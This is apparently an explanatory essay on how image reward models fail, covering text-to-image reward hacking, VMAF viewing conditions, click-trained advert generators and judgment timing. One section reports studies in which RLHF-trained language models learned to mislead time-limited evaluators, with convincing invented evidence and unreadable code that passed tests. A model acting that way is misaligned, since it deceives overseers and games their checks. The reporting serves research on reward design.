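They also suggest a reason why generators learn to make flawed pictures. Some prompts allow much higher scores than others, yet training usually sets the same target score for every prompt. When good pictures can't reach that target, the generator can only get closer to it by exploiting errors in the score.

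### Broken pictures under every reward

Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, looked for such effects in a real generator. They trained Janus-Pro, an open image generator, in versions with one billion and seven billion parameters. Each training run lasted about 3,000 steps and used one of four rewards:

- HPSv2
- Grounding DINO, an object detector that checks whether the requested objects are in the picture
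- ORM, a language model tuned to judge whether a picture matches its prompt
- HPSv2 and Grounding DINO together

Eight automatic measures of quality were tracked during training. Each reward mostly improved its own score and closely related ones. HPSv2 led to vivid, oversaturated pictures that followed the prompt less well, and the smaller generator's scores began to collapse soon after step 1,200. Grounding DINO and ORM led to plain scenes with a centered object, and aesthetic scores fell. The combined reward was steadier, but its pictures were still oversaturated.

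Structural artefacts appeared under all four rewards. Hong and colleagues show warped tennis rackets, duplicated limbs, and a human body merged with a bear's head. To find out why training had not removed such errors, they collected 202 pairs of pictures. Each pair shared a prompt, but people had judged one picture to be free of artefacts and the other to contain some. The team then checked whether each reward scored the artefact-free picture higher, counting a tie as half right.

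| Reward | Clean picture higher | Tie | Flawed picture higher | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aesthetic Score | 84 | 0 | 118 | 42% |
| HPSv2 | 108 | 0 | 94 | 53% |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 | 56% |
| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 | 58% |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 65% |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 68% |
| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 | 80% |

Guessing on 202 pairs would get 50% right on average, with a standard error of 3.5 percentage points. HPSv2's result is therefore no better than chance, and Aesthetic Score, which predicts how attractive people find a picture, did somewhat worse than chance. Two other measures of image quality also did badly, getting 104 and 80 pairs right. Grounding DINO and ORM gave both pictures the same score in about 70% of pairs. When their scores differed, they were right about three times in four, so their main problem was that most artefacts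 had no effect on their scores.

ImageReward did best among the existing rewards. Its raters ticked faults on a list before ranking the pictures, while HPSv2's raters ranked them mainly by appeal. This result would fit with closer inspection by raters producing a better reward model, but the two models also differ in their networks and training pictures. Hong and colleagues tested ImageReward on the pairs but did not train a generator with it.

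### A second reward for artefacts

The last row of the table is ArtifactReward, Hong and colleagues' own remedy. It gives a picture to Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a general vision-language model, and asks whether the picture contains artefacts. The score is the probability of "no" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". The team left the model unchanged and tuned only the wording of the question, using about 200 labelled pictures. A program collected the model's mistakes, had a language model suggest better wordings, and kept those that worked best. The final wording includes instructions to check things like lighting, object placement and blending errors, and to ignore deliberate artistic effects.

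Hong and colleagues don't report whether the 202 test pairs were separate from the pictures used for this tuning, so 80% may be too favourable. A fairer test is to train a generator with ArtifactReward added to HPSv2. The figures below come from GPT-4o, which graded the pictures on a benchmark called WISE.

| Generator | Training | Realism | Aesthetics |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 billion parameters | None | 0.36 | 0.38 |
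| 1 billion parameters | HPSv2 | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| 1 billion parameters | HPSv2 and ArtifactReward | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| 7 billion parameters | None | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| 7 billion parameters | HPSv2 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| 7 billion parameters | HPSv2 and ArtifactReward | 0.66 | 0.58 |

Adding ArtifactReward raised the pictures' realism scores from GPT-4o but lowered their aesthetics scores. Hong and colleagues think aesthetics fell because the colours became less exaggerated. For the smaller generator, realism rose by nearly twice as much as aesthetics fell, so the change is worthwhile unless aesthetics matters about twice as much as realism. People who glance at a picture on a phone may well weigh the two differently from people who inspect a print.

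Training on HPSv2 alone made the smaller generator more realistic and the larger one less so. A weak generator makes many obvious errors, and removing them makes its images look better both at a glance and under close inspection. A better generator has fewer obvious errors to fix, so more of its remaining gains in reward may have to come from changes such as stronger colour. Two generators are too few to establish this pattern, but the result suggests that rewards good enough for older generators may harm newer ones.

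These results are good evidence that generators can drift towards artefacts under several kinds of reward, but weaker evidence about the effects of training on quick judgments. Hong and colleagues did not vary how raters looked at pictures, and two of their four rewards did not aim to predict what people like. Most people would also notice some of the artefacts at a glance, such as a bear's head on a human body. In such cases the reward model has failed to predict even quick judgments, and the cause may lie in the reward model itself.

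### Raters or reward model

A reward model's input size is also a viewing condition. HPSv2's network splits its 224 by 224 pixel input into patches, which Wu and colleagues list as 14 pixels wide. If the original picture is 1,024 pixels wide, each patch covers 64 pixels of its width, and a finger 10 pixels wide shrinks to about two pixels.

According to *Reward-Instruct* (2025), most image reward models were trained on small inputs, such as 224 by 224 pixels, and generators trained with them at 1,024 by 1,024 struggle to keep fine detail. The paper's method also uses the original generator to guide training, because it can already produce sharp pictures at full size.

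Pinterest enlarged its reward model's input instead. *Pinterest Canvas* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that puts new backgrounds behind product photographs. It generates several candidates, and a reward model picks the one that goes to human reviewers. To capture fine detail, the team increased the reward model's input from 224 by 224 pixels to 416 by 608, the size at which the system generates candidates. The old format padded the picture to make it square, so the new one holds about seven times as many pixels of actual picture. Wang and colleagues don't report how much this change helped on its own. The system enlarges the chosen picture to 1,248 by 1,824 after scoring, so the reward model cannot detect flaws from that step.

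Their reviewers also show that a short look can be careful. They are trained, and they look at the original photograph for about five seconds and the generated picture for another five, then answer questions about defects in the product and the background. The reward model learns the probability that a reviewer will flag a defect. Five seconds is not much longer than a vote in a phone app takes, but these reviewers are looking for errors and have the original to compare with.

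A larger input does not guarantee a better reward model, because training on preferences can damage a network's ability to recognize what is in a picture. Su and colleagues tested this by checking whether reward models scored a correct description of a picture above an incorrect one. Both descriptions were paired with the same picture, so its beauty could not affect the result. HPSv2 was right 66% of the time and ImageReward 69%, where guessing would give 50%. HPSv3 was right 76.5% of the time, but Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the general model it was built from, was right 89.4% of the time. Preference training had lowered HPSv3's accuracy on this test by about 13 points while making it about ten points better at predicting people's choices.

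Su and colleagues attribute this to the training pairs. The two pictures in a pair often differ in style, artefacts and content, so a network can usually predict the winner from style alone and learns little about judging the other two. Changing fewer of the network's weights during training, or averaging the trained weights with the original ones, did not solve the problem. Adding pairs that show the same picture with a correct and an incorrect description did help. When these pairs made up about a quarter of the training data, a model much smaller than HPSv3 predicted preferences about as well and remained much better at judging content.

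The tests covered composition, position and counting but not artefacts, so they don't directly explain Hong and colleagues' results. But ArtifactReward uses the same type of model that HPSv3 was built from, and it chose the clean picture in 80% of pairs with no change to the network. So a model of this type can detect many artefacts when asked about them. It would be useful to run HPSv3 on the same 202 pairs. A score far below 80% would suggest that preference training had made it less sensitive to artefacts.

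HPSv2's raters were told to rank badly distorted pictures lower, but its score could not separate clean pictures from flawed ones. This failure also suggests a fault in the network or its input, at least for obvious errors. For subtle errors, such as a slack guitar string, another cause may be that raters never noticed them.

### The same problem in text

The best-known experiment on whether training can make errors harder for people to notice used language models. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) distinguish three kinds of reward: the quality developers want, such as a correct answer; the approval of people with limited time; and the automatic score that stands in for those people during training. People can still reject the outputs of a model that exploits only the automatic score, but if the model also exploits their weaknesses, they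 approve its errors.

The team trained one model to answer questions about long stories and argue for its answers, and another to write short programs. Thirty-five evaluators with experience in reading and question answering then had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students who knew the programming language had ten minutes to judge each program. The last two columns of the table show how often people accepted wrong outputs, counting only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

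| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs accepted before training | After training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reading, general chatbot preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Reading, judgments of similar answers | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three settings, while correctness barely changed. Evaluators used the full three minutes on the reading task both before and after training, and they spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model, so they did not put in less effort. The trained models' arguments were more consistent and their invented evidence more convincing. Their programs were harder to read, and some wrong ones passed every test the evaluators wrote.

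The people who judged the final outputs had time limits, but the rewards for the reading task did not come from people working under those limits. One reward imitated evaluators who had no time limit, and the other came from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare two chatbots' answers. The programming task is closer to training on quick judgments. Evaluators in a pilot study had checked programs with an average of 2.4 simple tests, so Wen and colleagues rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests in the data set. They also trained models directly on correctness, and those models misled people far less often when they were wrong. This suggests that a shallow check can cause the problem and a thorough one can reduce it.

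The reading results have not held up well. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the reward model never received the story. The model being trained received only the beginning, which in 86 to 88% of cases did not contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model could therefore reward an argument for sounding right but could not check whether it was true. Chandna and colleagues then repeated the version that used general chatbot preferences, this time with a newer model, and gave the full story to both the reward model and the model being trained. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the reward hacking disappeared. The reward hacking also disappeared when they used the newer model with the story cut as before, although accuracy hardly rose above chance.

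They repeated only this setting and did not rerun the human evaluation. For programming, they found that about a third of the problem descriptions were cut short and that programs could not exceed 384 tokens (words or pieces of words), which may have encouraged dense, unreadable code. They accept that training on human feedback can create an incentive to mislead people, but doubt that this experiment shows how often that happens in normal training.

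A reward model that never receives the story has much the same problem as one that receives a picture at 224 pixels, because in both cases the input lacks the evidence of an error. Chandna and colleagues' result therefore gives some support for fixing the reward model's input first.

No published experiment appears to have changed only the raters' viewing condition and then compared the resulting generators. The claim that quick judgments cause hidden defects to multiply is therefore an inference from the mathematics, from the time and size effects in the previous section, and from studies in which other things also varied. A direct test would randomly assign raters to judge the same pairs, and answer the same question, either in a few seconds on a phone or on a large screen with time to zoom. The researchers would train one reward model on each group's answers, use each model to train a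 copy of the same generator, and have new people judge both generators' pictures under both conditions. The reward models would need inputs large enough to preserve the defects. Otherwise, the two generators might turn out alike even if the raters had noticed very different things.

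## When is the ordinary, casual look the right standard?

Suppose that training on quick judgments really does fill a generator's pictures with defects that people miss at a glance. If the pictures never get more than a glance, it isn't obvious that anyone is worse off. The case for a deployment-matched target builds on this thought, and it rests on four premises:

1. People make media for a use, such as an advert in a feed or a film on a television.
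2. The value of a picture or recording in that use depends on what people perceive there.
3. A defect that nobody perceives costs nobody anything.
4. Effort that goes into removing such a defect is lost to qualities that people do perceive.

If all four are true, a reward model should predict the judgments of people in the conditions of use, and aiming at closer inspection makes the media worse for their audience. In the earlier example, a developer who targeted zoomed inspection would give phone-feed viewers the plain picture, even though on average they slightly prefer the striking one with the merged hand.

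### One picture, several uses

The developer of a general image generator rarely knows what a picture is for, since one user wants a slide and the next wants wallpaper. This uncertainty is a reason to estimate the mix of uses. It doesn't by itself favour close inspection, which is just another viewing condition and probably a rare one. Developers can also measure part of the mix. For *Learning Flexible Generalization in Video Quality Assessment*, an Android app recorded the screen, its brightness and the surrounding light during more than 250,000 comparisons of compressed videos on over 300 devices.

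A harder problem is that people may judge the same picture differently for different purposes, even on the same screen. In *Understanding Subjectivity through the Lens of Motivational Context in Model-Generated Image Satisfaction*, Dutta, Chen and colleagues (2024) had nine annotators rate generated images for 1,338 prompts, from 1 to 4, on how well they would work as a t-shirt graphic, a presentation visual or a phone background. The researchers told the annotators to ignore the images' dimensions. The annotators worked in three groups of three. Each group judged a third of the prompts for each use, and a different group rated each prompt for each of the three uses. One picture of a hedgehog got 4, 3 and 3 as a t-shirt graphic but 1, 3 and 2 as a phone background.

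The table shows agreement as Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when ratings match perfectly and 0 when they match no better than chance.

| Comparison | Agreement |
| --- | --- |
| Within phone backgrounds | 0.347 |
| Within presentations | 0.436 |
| Within t-shirts | 0.447 |
| T-shirts with phone backgrounds | 0.293 |
| Phone backgrounds with presentations | 0.302 |
| Presentations with t-shirts | 0.458 |

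At first sight, only phone backgrounds stand apart, because ratings for presentations and t-shirts agree with each other as well as ratings for either use agree among themselves. But the figures are not directly comparable. Within a use, Dutta and colleagues compared one person with the average of two others. Between uses, they compared averages of three people, which are less noisy. Let r be the correlation between two people who judge for the same use. One person's correlation with the average of two others is then

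r · √(2 / (1 + r)),

and if the use made no difference, the correlation between two averages of three would be

3r / (1 + 2r).

If we treat alpha as a correlation, the figures within each use predict about 0.58 for the two pairs that include phone backgrounds and 0.63 for presentations with t-shirts. The actual figures are much lower, so the purpose probably mattered for all three uses. Differences between the groups may explain some of the gap, and nine people is a very small panel.

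Matching the screen is therefore not enough, because a rater also needs to know what the picture is for. Most preference collections leave this out. Dutta and colleagues always gave raters a purpose, so their data can't show which use the ratings would resemble if no purpose were given.

### Defects that only a few people notice

Some errors harm people who never notice them. If an advert shows a bag with a pocket that the real bag lacks, the buyer is harmed even if the picture looks convincing. Zooming in would not reveal the error, so somebody has to compare the picture with the product. Such errors are a reason not to judge media by appearance alone, but they don't favour a closer look over a casual one.

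A more serious difficulty is that few defects go completely unnoticed. The merged hand has a visibility of 0.1, so 100,000 out of a million feed viewers notice it. A defender of the deployment-matched target can answer that the average already counts these viewers, since the merged hand lowers the picture's average value in the feed by 0.3. The premise about unseen defects should then be that a defect lowers a picture's value more the more people notice it and the more it bothers them. This version is hard to dispute, at least for a picture that stays in its first use.

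Even so, pairwise votes are a poor measure of how much the merged hand lowers the striking picture's value. Raters who miss the hand compare an appeal of 1.0 with 0.6, so by the Bradley-Terry formula 60% of them choose the striking picture. Of those who notice it, 7% choose that picture. The striking picture's average value falls below the plain picture's when visibility passes 0.13, but it keeps a majority of the votes until visibility passes 0.19.

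The gap is much wider for worse errors. If the defect is ten times as severe, the plain picture has the higher average value once 1.3% of viewers notice it. But a viewer who notices gets only one vote, however much the defect bothers them, so the striking picture keeps its majority until about one rater in six notices. A reward model trained on casual votes gives too little weight to rare, serious errors, even if the only aim is to please casual viewers. Developers could correct this by also asking how much a fault bothers people, or by penalizing known serious errors separately.

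### Netflix's precedent

Video streaming companies have for years judged quality by how videos look under normal viewing conditions. Netflix's metric VMAF (Video Multimethod Assessment Fusion) predicts how people will rate the quality of a compressed video. Li (2019), in *VMAF*, traces its development back to 2014 and says it can help decide, for example, whether an episode at a fixed data rate will look better in high definition with some blockiness or in standard definition without it.

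VMAF compares a compressed video with the original and measures things like lost detail. A regression trained on people's ratings then combines the measurements into a score from 0 to 100. The ratings ran from "bad" to "excellent", which correspond to scores of roughly 20 and 100. According to Streaming Learning Center's *Best Practices for Netflix's VMAF Metric*, a score of 70 means an average viewer would rate the video between "fair" and "good".

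That interpretation holds only for one viewing condition. According to Netflix's documentation, *Models*, the raters for the default version watched a 1080p television in a living-room-like setting from three screen heights away, the critical distance for appreciating 1080p video. This condition is ordinary but fairly demanding, because someone on a sofa further back would miss some of what those raters saw.

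In *VMAF v1* (Bampis, Li and colleagues, 2026), Netflix's engineers put the typical phone viewing distance at four to five screen heights. At that distance, 1080p video has 76 to 95 pixels per degree, compared with 57 at three screen heights. Artifacts are therefore harder to see on the phone, and VMAF's phone model gives the same file a higher score. Once that score reaches 100, extra data doesn't benefit phone viewers.

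The original phone model converted the standard television score to a phone score with a quadratic curve fitted to people's ratings. Because the curve rises throughout, the model gives files the same ranking for phones as for television, including any ties. Netflix could use the model to judge when a file was good enough for phones, but the model could not represent a case like the two pictures in the feed, where the order depends on the viewing condition.

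Bampis and colleagues replaced the curve in June 2026 for a related reason, saying it was hard to extend to viewing conditions unlike those in the original tests. According to a summary of their post, thenote.app's *VMAF v1*, the new version is a single model that adjusts the measurements themselves for viewing distance. Different kinds of damage can then fade at different rates as the viewer moves away, so which of two files scores higher can change with distance.

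The new version is also more sensitive to blockiness, which the old one tended to underrate at low data rates. Netflix fixed this without needing a stricter target viewing condition, because people could already see the blockiness from the sofa.

### Where compression and generation differ

A compressed picture always has an original, and any difference from it is damage. Encoders can cause only certain kinds of damage, such as blur, blocks and bands of colour. A generator creates the whole picture, so its errors aren't limited in this way, and many of them, such as a shadow that falls the wrong way, stay visible from farther away. Whether people notice these errors depends on where they look, which we can't predict from pixels per degree.

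Netflix also keeps the original, so it can send a better file when someone switches from a phone to a television. A generated picture often exists only in the version that was good enough for the feed. A closer parallel would be a generator that makes a carefully checked master copy, from which the developer derives a smaller file for phones.

The premise about wasted effort is clearly true of compression. At a fixed data rate, bits used for invisible grain can't be used for a visible face, and sending fewer bits saves bandwidth. Generators have no comparable limit. Drawing five fingers instead of six takes no more computation and needn't make the colours duller. Hong and colleagues' generators lost aesthetic quality with an artefact reward, but they may have lost little more than exaggerated colour, which some viewers won't miss. Raters' time is scarce, though, and they make fewer judgments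 per hour when they look more closely. For generated media, then, the premise applies to the work of collecting judgments, which a developer does once for millions of pictures.

VMAF could be manipulated even though it compares a video with its original. Streaming Learning Center's *Netflix Addresses VMAF Hackability with New Model* describes how enhancing the image, such as by sharpening a video before compressing it, could inflate the score because two of the underlying measurements respond too strongly to enhancement. Netflix released a version of the metric that removes the effect. Training a generator offers more ways to inflate a score than adjusting an encoder's few settings, because training can change everything about the pictures. The oversaturated colours that Hong and colleagues saw after training on HPSv2 resemble the effect of sharpening, but there is no original to measure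 the excess against.

### Advertising images trained on clicks

Online advertising comes closest to a deployment-matched reward for generated pictures. People see the advert on their own device, at its real size, while doing something else, so nobody has to imitate the viewing condition. Their clicks provide the judgments. Clicks are what the advertiser wants, though they may not reveal what viewers want.

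In *CTR-Driven Advertising Image Generation with Multimodal Large Language Models*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2025) describe a system from the Chinese retailer JD.com that generates new backgrounds for product photographs. They trained a reward model on 1.15 million pairs of adverts, with both adverts in a pair showing the same product, to predict which had the higher click-through rate (the share of showings that lead to a click). They then used its predictions to train a language model that writes background descriptions for an image generator.

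The reward model picked the right advert in 58.6% of test pairs, and in 56.2% on a public data set. General models such as GPT-4o scored close to 50%. These figures are low partly because clicks are noisy. Each advert in the test pairs had at least 1,000 showings, and the click rates in a pair differed by at least 5% in relative terms. If one showing in 20 leads to a click, 1,000 showings produce about 50 clicks, give or take seven by chance. A 5% difference is only two or three clicks, so some predictions counted as wrong were probably right. The training pairs were noisier, since an advert needed only 50 showings to be included.

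Even a weak reward model can be useful over millions of showings. In a test with more than 60 million impressions, adding the new images raised the click rate by a relative 2%, which would raise a rate of 5% to 5.1%.

Training on predicted clicks also made backgrounds less likely to suit their products. In each evaluation, advertising professionals judged the backgrounds for 1,000 products. The share that suited the product fell from 84.2% before this training to 59.7% after five rounds with clicks as the only goal. Chen and colleagues give the example of a sporty background that suits running shoes but ends up behind cosmetics. When they also trained the language model to favour a description paired with its own product over the same description paired with an altered or different product, the share fell only to 79.8%.

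In a separate one-week test, this version raised clicks by 7.4% over the untuned system, while training on clicks alone raised them by 5.7%. Professionals had made sure that every image in the test matched its product, so the test can't show whether, or how much, mismatched backgrounds put buyers off.

*Evolving Creatives with Clicks* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes JD.com's successor system, which drops the learned reward because it was only about 58% accurate. A language model suggests edits to existing adverts, such as a cleaner layout or shorter text, and an image editor makes them. JD.com then shows the edited adverts to shoppers and uses their clicks to teach the language model which suggestions to prefer. This produced 68,704 pairs of better and worse suggestions. In a one-week test with about 20 million impressions, the edited adverts got 6.86% more clicks than the originals.

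The 2025 system gained only 0.20% in the same test, which could easily be chance, but it was at a disadvantage because it was designed to describe backgrounds, not to suggest edits. Google's Gemini, a general model, is a better comparison. Its suggestions gained 5.52%, and those from OpenAI's GPT gained 3.25%. Zhang and colleagues' own model gained just 0.68% when they trained it on the clicks by a standard method. It overtook Gemini only after they added a term that made it insensitive to the order of its suggestions. Training on clicks may well have helped, but a capable model without it achieved most of the gain.

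The results do support part of the case for matching deployment. Zhang and colleagues also ranked the methods' pictures with four automatic measures of appearance, including a reward model trained on the Pick-a-Pic data. Shoppers clicked on Gemini's and GPT's edits far more than on those from the standard click training, but the measures ranked them lower on average. General appeal was therefore a poor guide to success in this use. The gain also varied by page, from 4.23% on the shopping cart page to 13.32% on the order page.

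Taobao, another Chinese shopping platform, built *Creative4U* (2025) to select adverts instead of generating them. Its training data came from annotators who compared two adverts using a ten-question protocol, considering text, layout, background and other details before answering which one a user was more likely to click. The model's choices matched theirs on 79.1% of test pairs. This is not comparable with JD.com's 58.6%, because annotators' answers are more consistent than clicks and Taobao had removed pairs that were hard to tell apart.

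Taobao then tested *Creative4U* on real shoppers for a month. Without the platform's usual ranking software, the model's choices got 7.07% more clicks than random ones, while those of a rival method that learns from clicks got 4.67% more. With the ranking software, the gains were 3.75% and 2.43%. *Creative4U* also raised purchases per click by 2.48% and 1.69% in the two settings, so the extra clicks did not come only from curiosity.

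| System | Source of judgments | Accuracy on pairs | Gain in clicks | Compared with |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chen and colleagues | Past clicks | 58.6% | 2% | Adverts without the new images |
| Zhang and colleagues | Clicks on edited adverts | No reward model | 6.86% | Original adverts |
| *Creative4U* | Annotators with a protocol | 79.1% | 7.07% or 3.75% | Random choice |

The Taobao result illustrates the difference between the viewing condition a reward model targets and the one its raters work in. Careful annotators who ask what a hurried shopper would click may predict that shopper's behavior better than a few of the shopper's own noisy clicks would. A developer who agrees that the target should match deployment can therefore still employ careful raters.

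All of JD.com's click results also depend on careful looking, because in both papers professionals checked the images before the public saw them. Zhang and colleagues had them check every edited advert for visual quality and for whether the background suited the product. The experiments are therefore good evidence that casual reactions can be used to choose among acceptable pictures, but they provide no evidence that casual reactions alone are enough to keep the pictures acceptable.

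### Viewers with a button

Clicks measure attraction, but they are a poor measure of when low quality starts to bother someone. Asking people isn't ideal either, because the question makes them look for faults. Janowski, Pinson and colleagues (2026), in *Fix Your Netflix Experiment*, tried to avoid asking. They recruited 40 people, mostly through Facebook and an association for older people, and had each of them watch a film of their choice on Netflix. The viewers sat on a sofa three screen heights from a 55-inch television.

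Recorded instructions warned the viewers that the quality could drop and told them to walk to the television and press a button if this disturbed their viewing. The button restored the best quality. About every 90 seconds, the system switched to the next lower data rate that Netflix offered for the film. The viewers did not have to rate anything, and pressing the button was slightly inconvenient because getting up interrupted the film.

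Several months later, 35 of them returned for a conventional laboratory test at the same viewing distance. They rated 171 five-second clips from "bad" to "excellent". The clips covered the whole VMAF range evenly, so the team could compare people's behavior with their ratings.

After removing incomplete and unreliable data, Janowski and colleagues had 31 viewers, who pressed the button between 6 and 25 times each. They fitted a curve to each viewer's presses:

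P(press at quality v) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(α − v))).

Here v is the VMAF score, α is the score at which the viewer has a 50% chance of pressing, and β measures how consistent the viewer is. One viewer had an α of 84 and a β of 0.6, which gives a 3% chance of pressing at a score of 90 and a 92% chance at 80. Another had an α of 69 and a β of only 0.08, so the chance rose slowly as the score fell, from 16% at 90 to 82% at 50.

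The thresholds were spread almost evenly over a wide range. At the extremes, one person refused to watch anything below 91 and another kept watching at 34. Most of what people watched scored above 80, and very little scored below 50. The team divided the viewers into a relaxed group, with a threshold between "fair" and "good" on the rating scale, and a demanding group, with a threshold between "good" and "excellent". So even the relaxed viewers, who were absorbed in a film and hadn't been asked for their opinion, generally got up before the quality fell far below "good".

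This conclusion needs some caution because the film returned to its best quality after every press and declined in steps, so people would have seen a lot of high-quality video whatever their tastes. The instructions also told them to expect drops, and the regular drops probably kept them alert. As the team acknowledges, some may have pressed whenever they noticed a change, even if it didn't spoil the film. The analysis also left out three people who never pressed. At least one had misunderstood the instructions, but another explained that the quality never became bad enough, so the analysis may have excluded a very tolerant viewer.

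The comparison with the laboratory ratings gives some support to the worry that asking changes behaviour. People who rated clips more generously tended to have lower thresholds, but the correlation was only −0.37, so rating habits accounted for about 14% of the variation in thresholds. Four viewers never let the score drop below 80 during their film. In the laboratory ratings, the same four rated clips below 80 "good" or "excellent" 14 to 24% of the time. When asked, they sometimes accepted quality that they would have got up to fix while watching a film on the laboratory's sofa.

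The two tests differed in more than whether viewers were asked for a rating, however. The laboratory clips included some terrible ones, and a mediocre clip looks better after a terrible one. Viewers of the film were comparing the picture with the excellent one they had seen a few minutes earlier. The clips also lasted only five seconds, which gives a fault little time to become irritating. To isolate the effect of asking, an experiment could show all viewers the same film with the same decline in picture quality, ask half of them to rate it, and give the other half only the button.

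Janowski and colleagues also found a much stronger correlation, 0.89, between the thresholds from the film and thresholds estimated from the ratings when they assumed that the two groups used the rating scale differently. But they had separated the groups by hand on a plot of the same data, which would raise the correlation even if the groups didn't exist. The idea of two groups has some independent support from a 2012 study by Sackl and colleagues, in which viewers could spend a small sum on better video or keep the money. About a fifth spent as much as they could, and another fifth spent 15% of that or less.

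If viewers differ this much, a target based on the average casual viewer will disappoint many people. A video that scores 80 would satisfy the relaxed group, but the demanding group would press the button. For a company that loses customers one at a time, the demanding group may matter out of proportion to its size.

The experiment tested compression on a television, so its thresholds don't apply to a merged hand in a phone feed. It does show that a developer can't assume a low standard just because people are watching for pleasure. Someone watching television for two hours has far more chances to be annoyed by a fault than someone voting after four seconds in a phone app, so a video generator for television that learns from such votes is trained for the wrong viewing conditions.

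For short videos on phones, Janowski and colleagues propose a version in which people press a button when they notice a distortion and swipe to the next video when the quality is too low to continue. Applied to generated videos, the button presses would help estimate how visible a defect is, and the swipes would indicate how severe it is. A reward model could then learn both from people watching much as they normally do.

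## Does a careful judgment count for more than a quick one?

A deployment-matched target takes people's reactions in ordinary use at face value. But people sometimes disagree with their own earlier reactions. They may have missed a flaw, such as a merged hand, or they may have seen everything that mattered and chosen on an impulse they no longer endorse. In the formula value = appeal − visibility × severity, missed flaws fall under visibility and impulsive choices fall under appeal, because the picture attracts the person more in the moment than it pleases them over time.

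Suppose a woman is choosing between two portraits for her phone background. One is plain, and the other glows with orange and teal light but shows a hand with six fingers. After two seconds she picks the glowing one, but after a minute she has noticed the extra finger and picks the plain one. The developer then fixes the hand and asks her again. This time she picks the glowing portrait both after two seconds and after a minute, because she saw the colours from the start and learns nothing new about them by looking longer. After two weeks of seeing the portrait every time she unlocks her phone, she is tired of the glare and replaces it.

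A longer look helped her with the finger but not with the colours. It can help when a little thought is enough to overcome an impulse, but she needed two weeks of use to overcome this one. A reward model trained on her one-minute judgments would still reward the glare.

### Two selves and a bowl of chips

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) mathematically models such impulses on online platforms that infer what users want from what they do. It begins with the example of a party guest who eats nearly all the potato chips in a bowl. The host may conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, while the guest hopes that someone will take it away. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would have been fine.

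Each user in the model has two selves, an impulsive system 1 and a forward-looking system 2. The user views items such as posts or videos one at a time. With probability p, an item appeals to system 1, and the user moves on to the next item without considering whether to leave. Otherwise system 2 decides whether to stay. System 2 gets an average value of v from each item while it is interested, and after each item it stays interested with probability q. For each item viewed, the user gives up W, the value of whatever else they could be doing.

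System 2 stays interested for 1/(1 − q) items on average, and the user gains v − W from each. After that the user would like to leave, but can't do so until an item fails to appeal to system 1. This takes another p/(1 − p) items on average, and each costs W. Therefore

average length of visit = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

average value to user = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

Kleinberg and colleagues assume that users can foresee the average value of a visit and stay away if it is negative. The table uses invented numbers, with v = 2 and W = 1.

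| Content | p | q | Items per visit | Value to user |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting point | 0 | 0.90 | 10 | 10 |
| More tempting | 0.50 | 0.90 | 11 | 9 |
| Much more tempting | 0.80 | 0.90 | 14 | 6 |
| As tempting as possible before the user quits | 0.91 | 0.90 | 20 | 0 |
| Interesting for longer | 0 | 0.95 | 20 | 20 |

A platform that measures only the length of visits can't tell the last two rows apart, although the user gains nothing in one and 20 in the other. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if only p changes, the content that keeps users longest always gives them a value of zero. As long as the value is positive, raising p makes visits longer, so visits are longest just before users stop coming. This would explain why some heavy users suddenly delete their accounts. The exact figure of zero depends on users' foresight, though, because users who overestimated the value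 of a visit would keep coming after it had become negative.

Temptation isn't always harmful. In another of Kleinberg and colleagues' examples, more tempting content is also somewhat better. If v is 2 + 0.4p, the value of a visit rises from 10 to 11 as p goes from zero to 0.5, then falls to zero at a p of about 0.93, where visits are longest. Slightly stronger colours could similarly improve a picture, even if much stronger ones would make it tiresome.

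The model is about how long people stay, while most image reward models learn from choices between two pictures, so the proof doesn't carry over directly. It applies more closely to generators that learn from viewing time or, like JD.com's, from clicks. Choices, viewing time and clicks all have the same underlying problem, which is that one number reflects both temptation and value. Kleinberg and colleagues compare a platform with a vast choice of content to a host who can engineer chips so that guests eat as many as possible. The comparison fits a generator even better, because a generator makes the content itself.

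Kleinberg and colleagues also treat system 2's preferences as the person's actual preferences. This seems right for the guest who regrets the chips. It's less obvious for someone who enjoys a garish picture and is only embarrassed to admit it. Raters with plenty of time may choose what they think they ought to like rather than what they do like.

### Daylight and the key in the wine

The philosopher David Hume made a classic case for careful judgment in *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757). He thought some people's taste was better than others', even though he believed that beauty exists in the mind of the person who perceives it, not in the object. For example, he thought that anyone who put the poet John Ogilby on a level with Milton would look ridiculous.

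Hume argues that only some judgments come from a fair trial. To test whether something is beautiful, we must choose "a proper time and place" and bring a calm mind and "a due attention to the object". If any of these is missing, the trial will mislead us. He compares beauty to colour, which he also thought existed only in the senses. We still call the colour that a healthy eye sees in daylight the true one. By the same reasoning, a developer can treat one viewing condition as the standard without believing that a picture has some quality independent of its viewers.

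This supports a scrutiny target less than it may seem to. Daylight is good for seeing colours, but it's also the usual light, and Hume didn't propose using a magnifying glass. His comparison shows that one condition can serve as the standard, but not that the standard should be the most revealing condition available.

Hume retells a story from *Don Quixote* that comes closer to supporting careful judgment. Two of Sancho Panza's relatives are asked to judge a cask of wine that is supposed to be excellent. Both say it is good, but one notices a slight taste of leather and the other a slight taste of iron. People laugh at them both until someone empties the cask and finds an old key on a leather thong.

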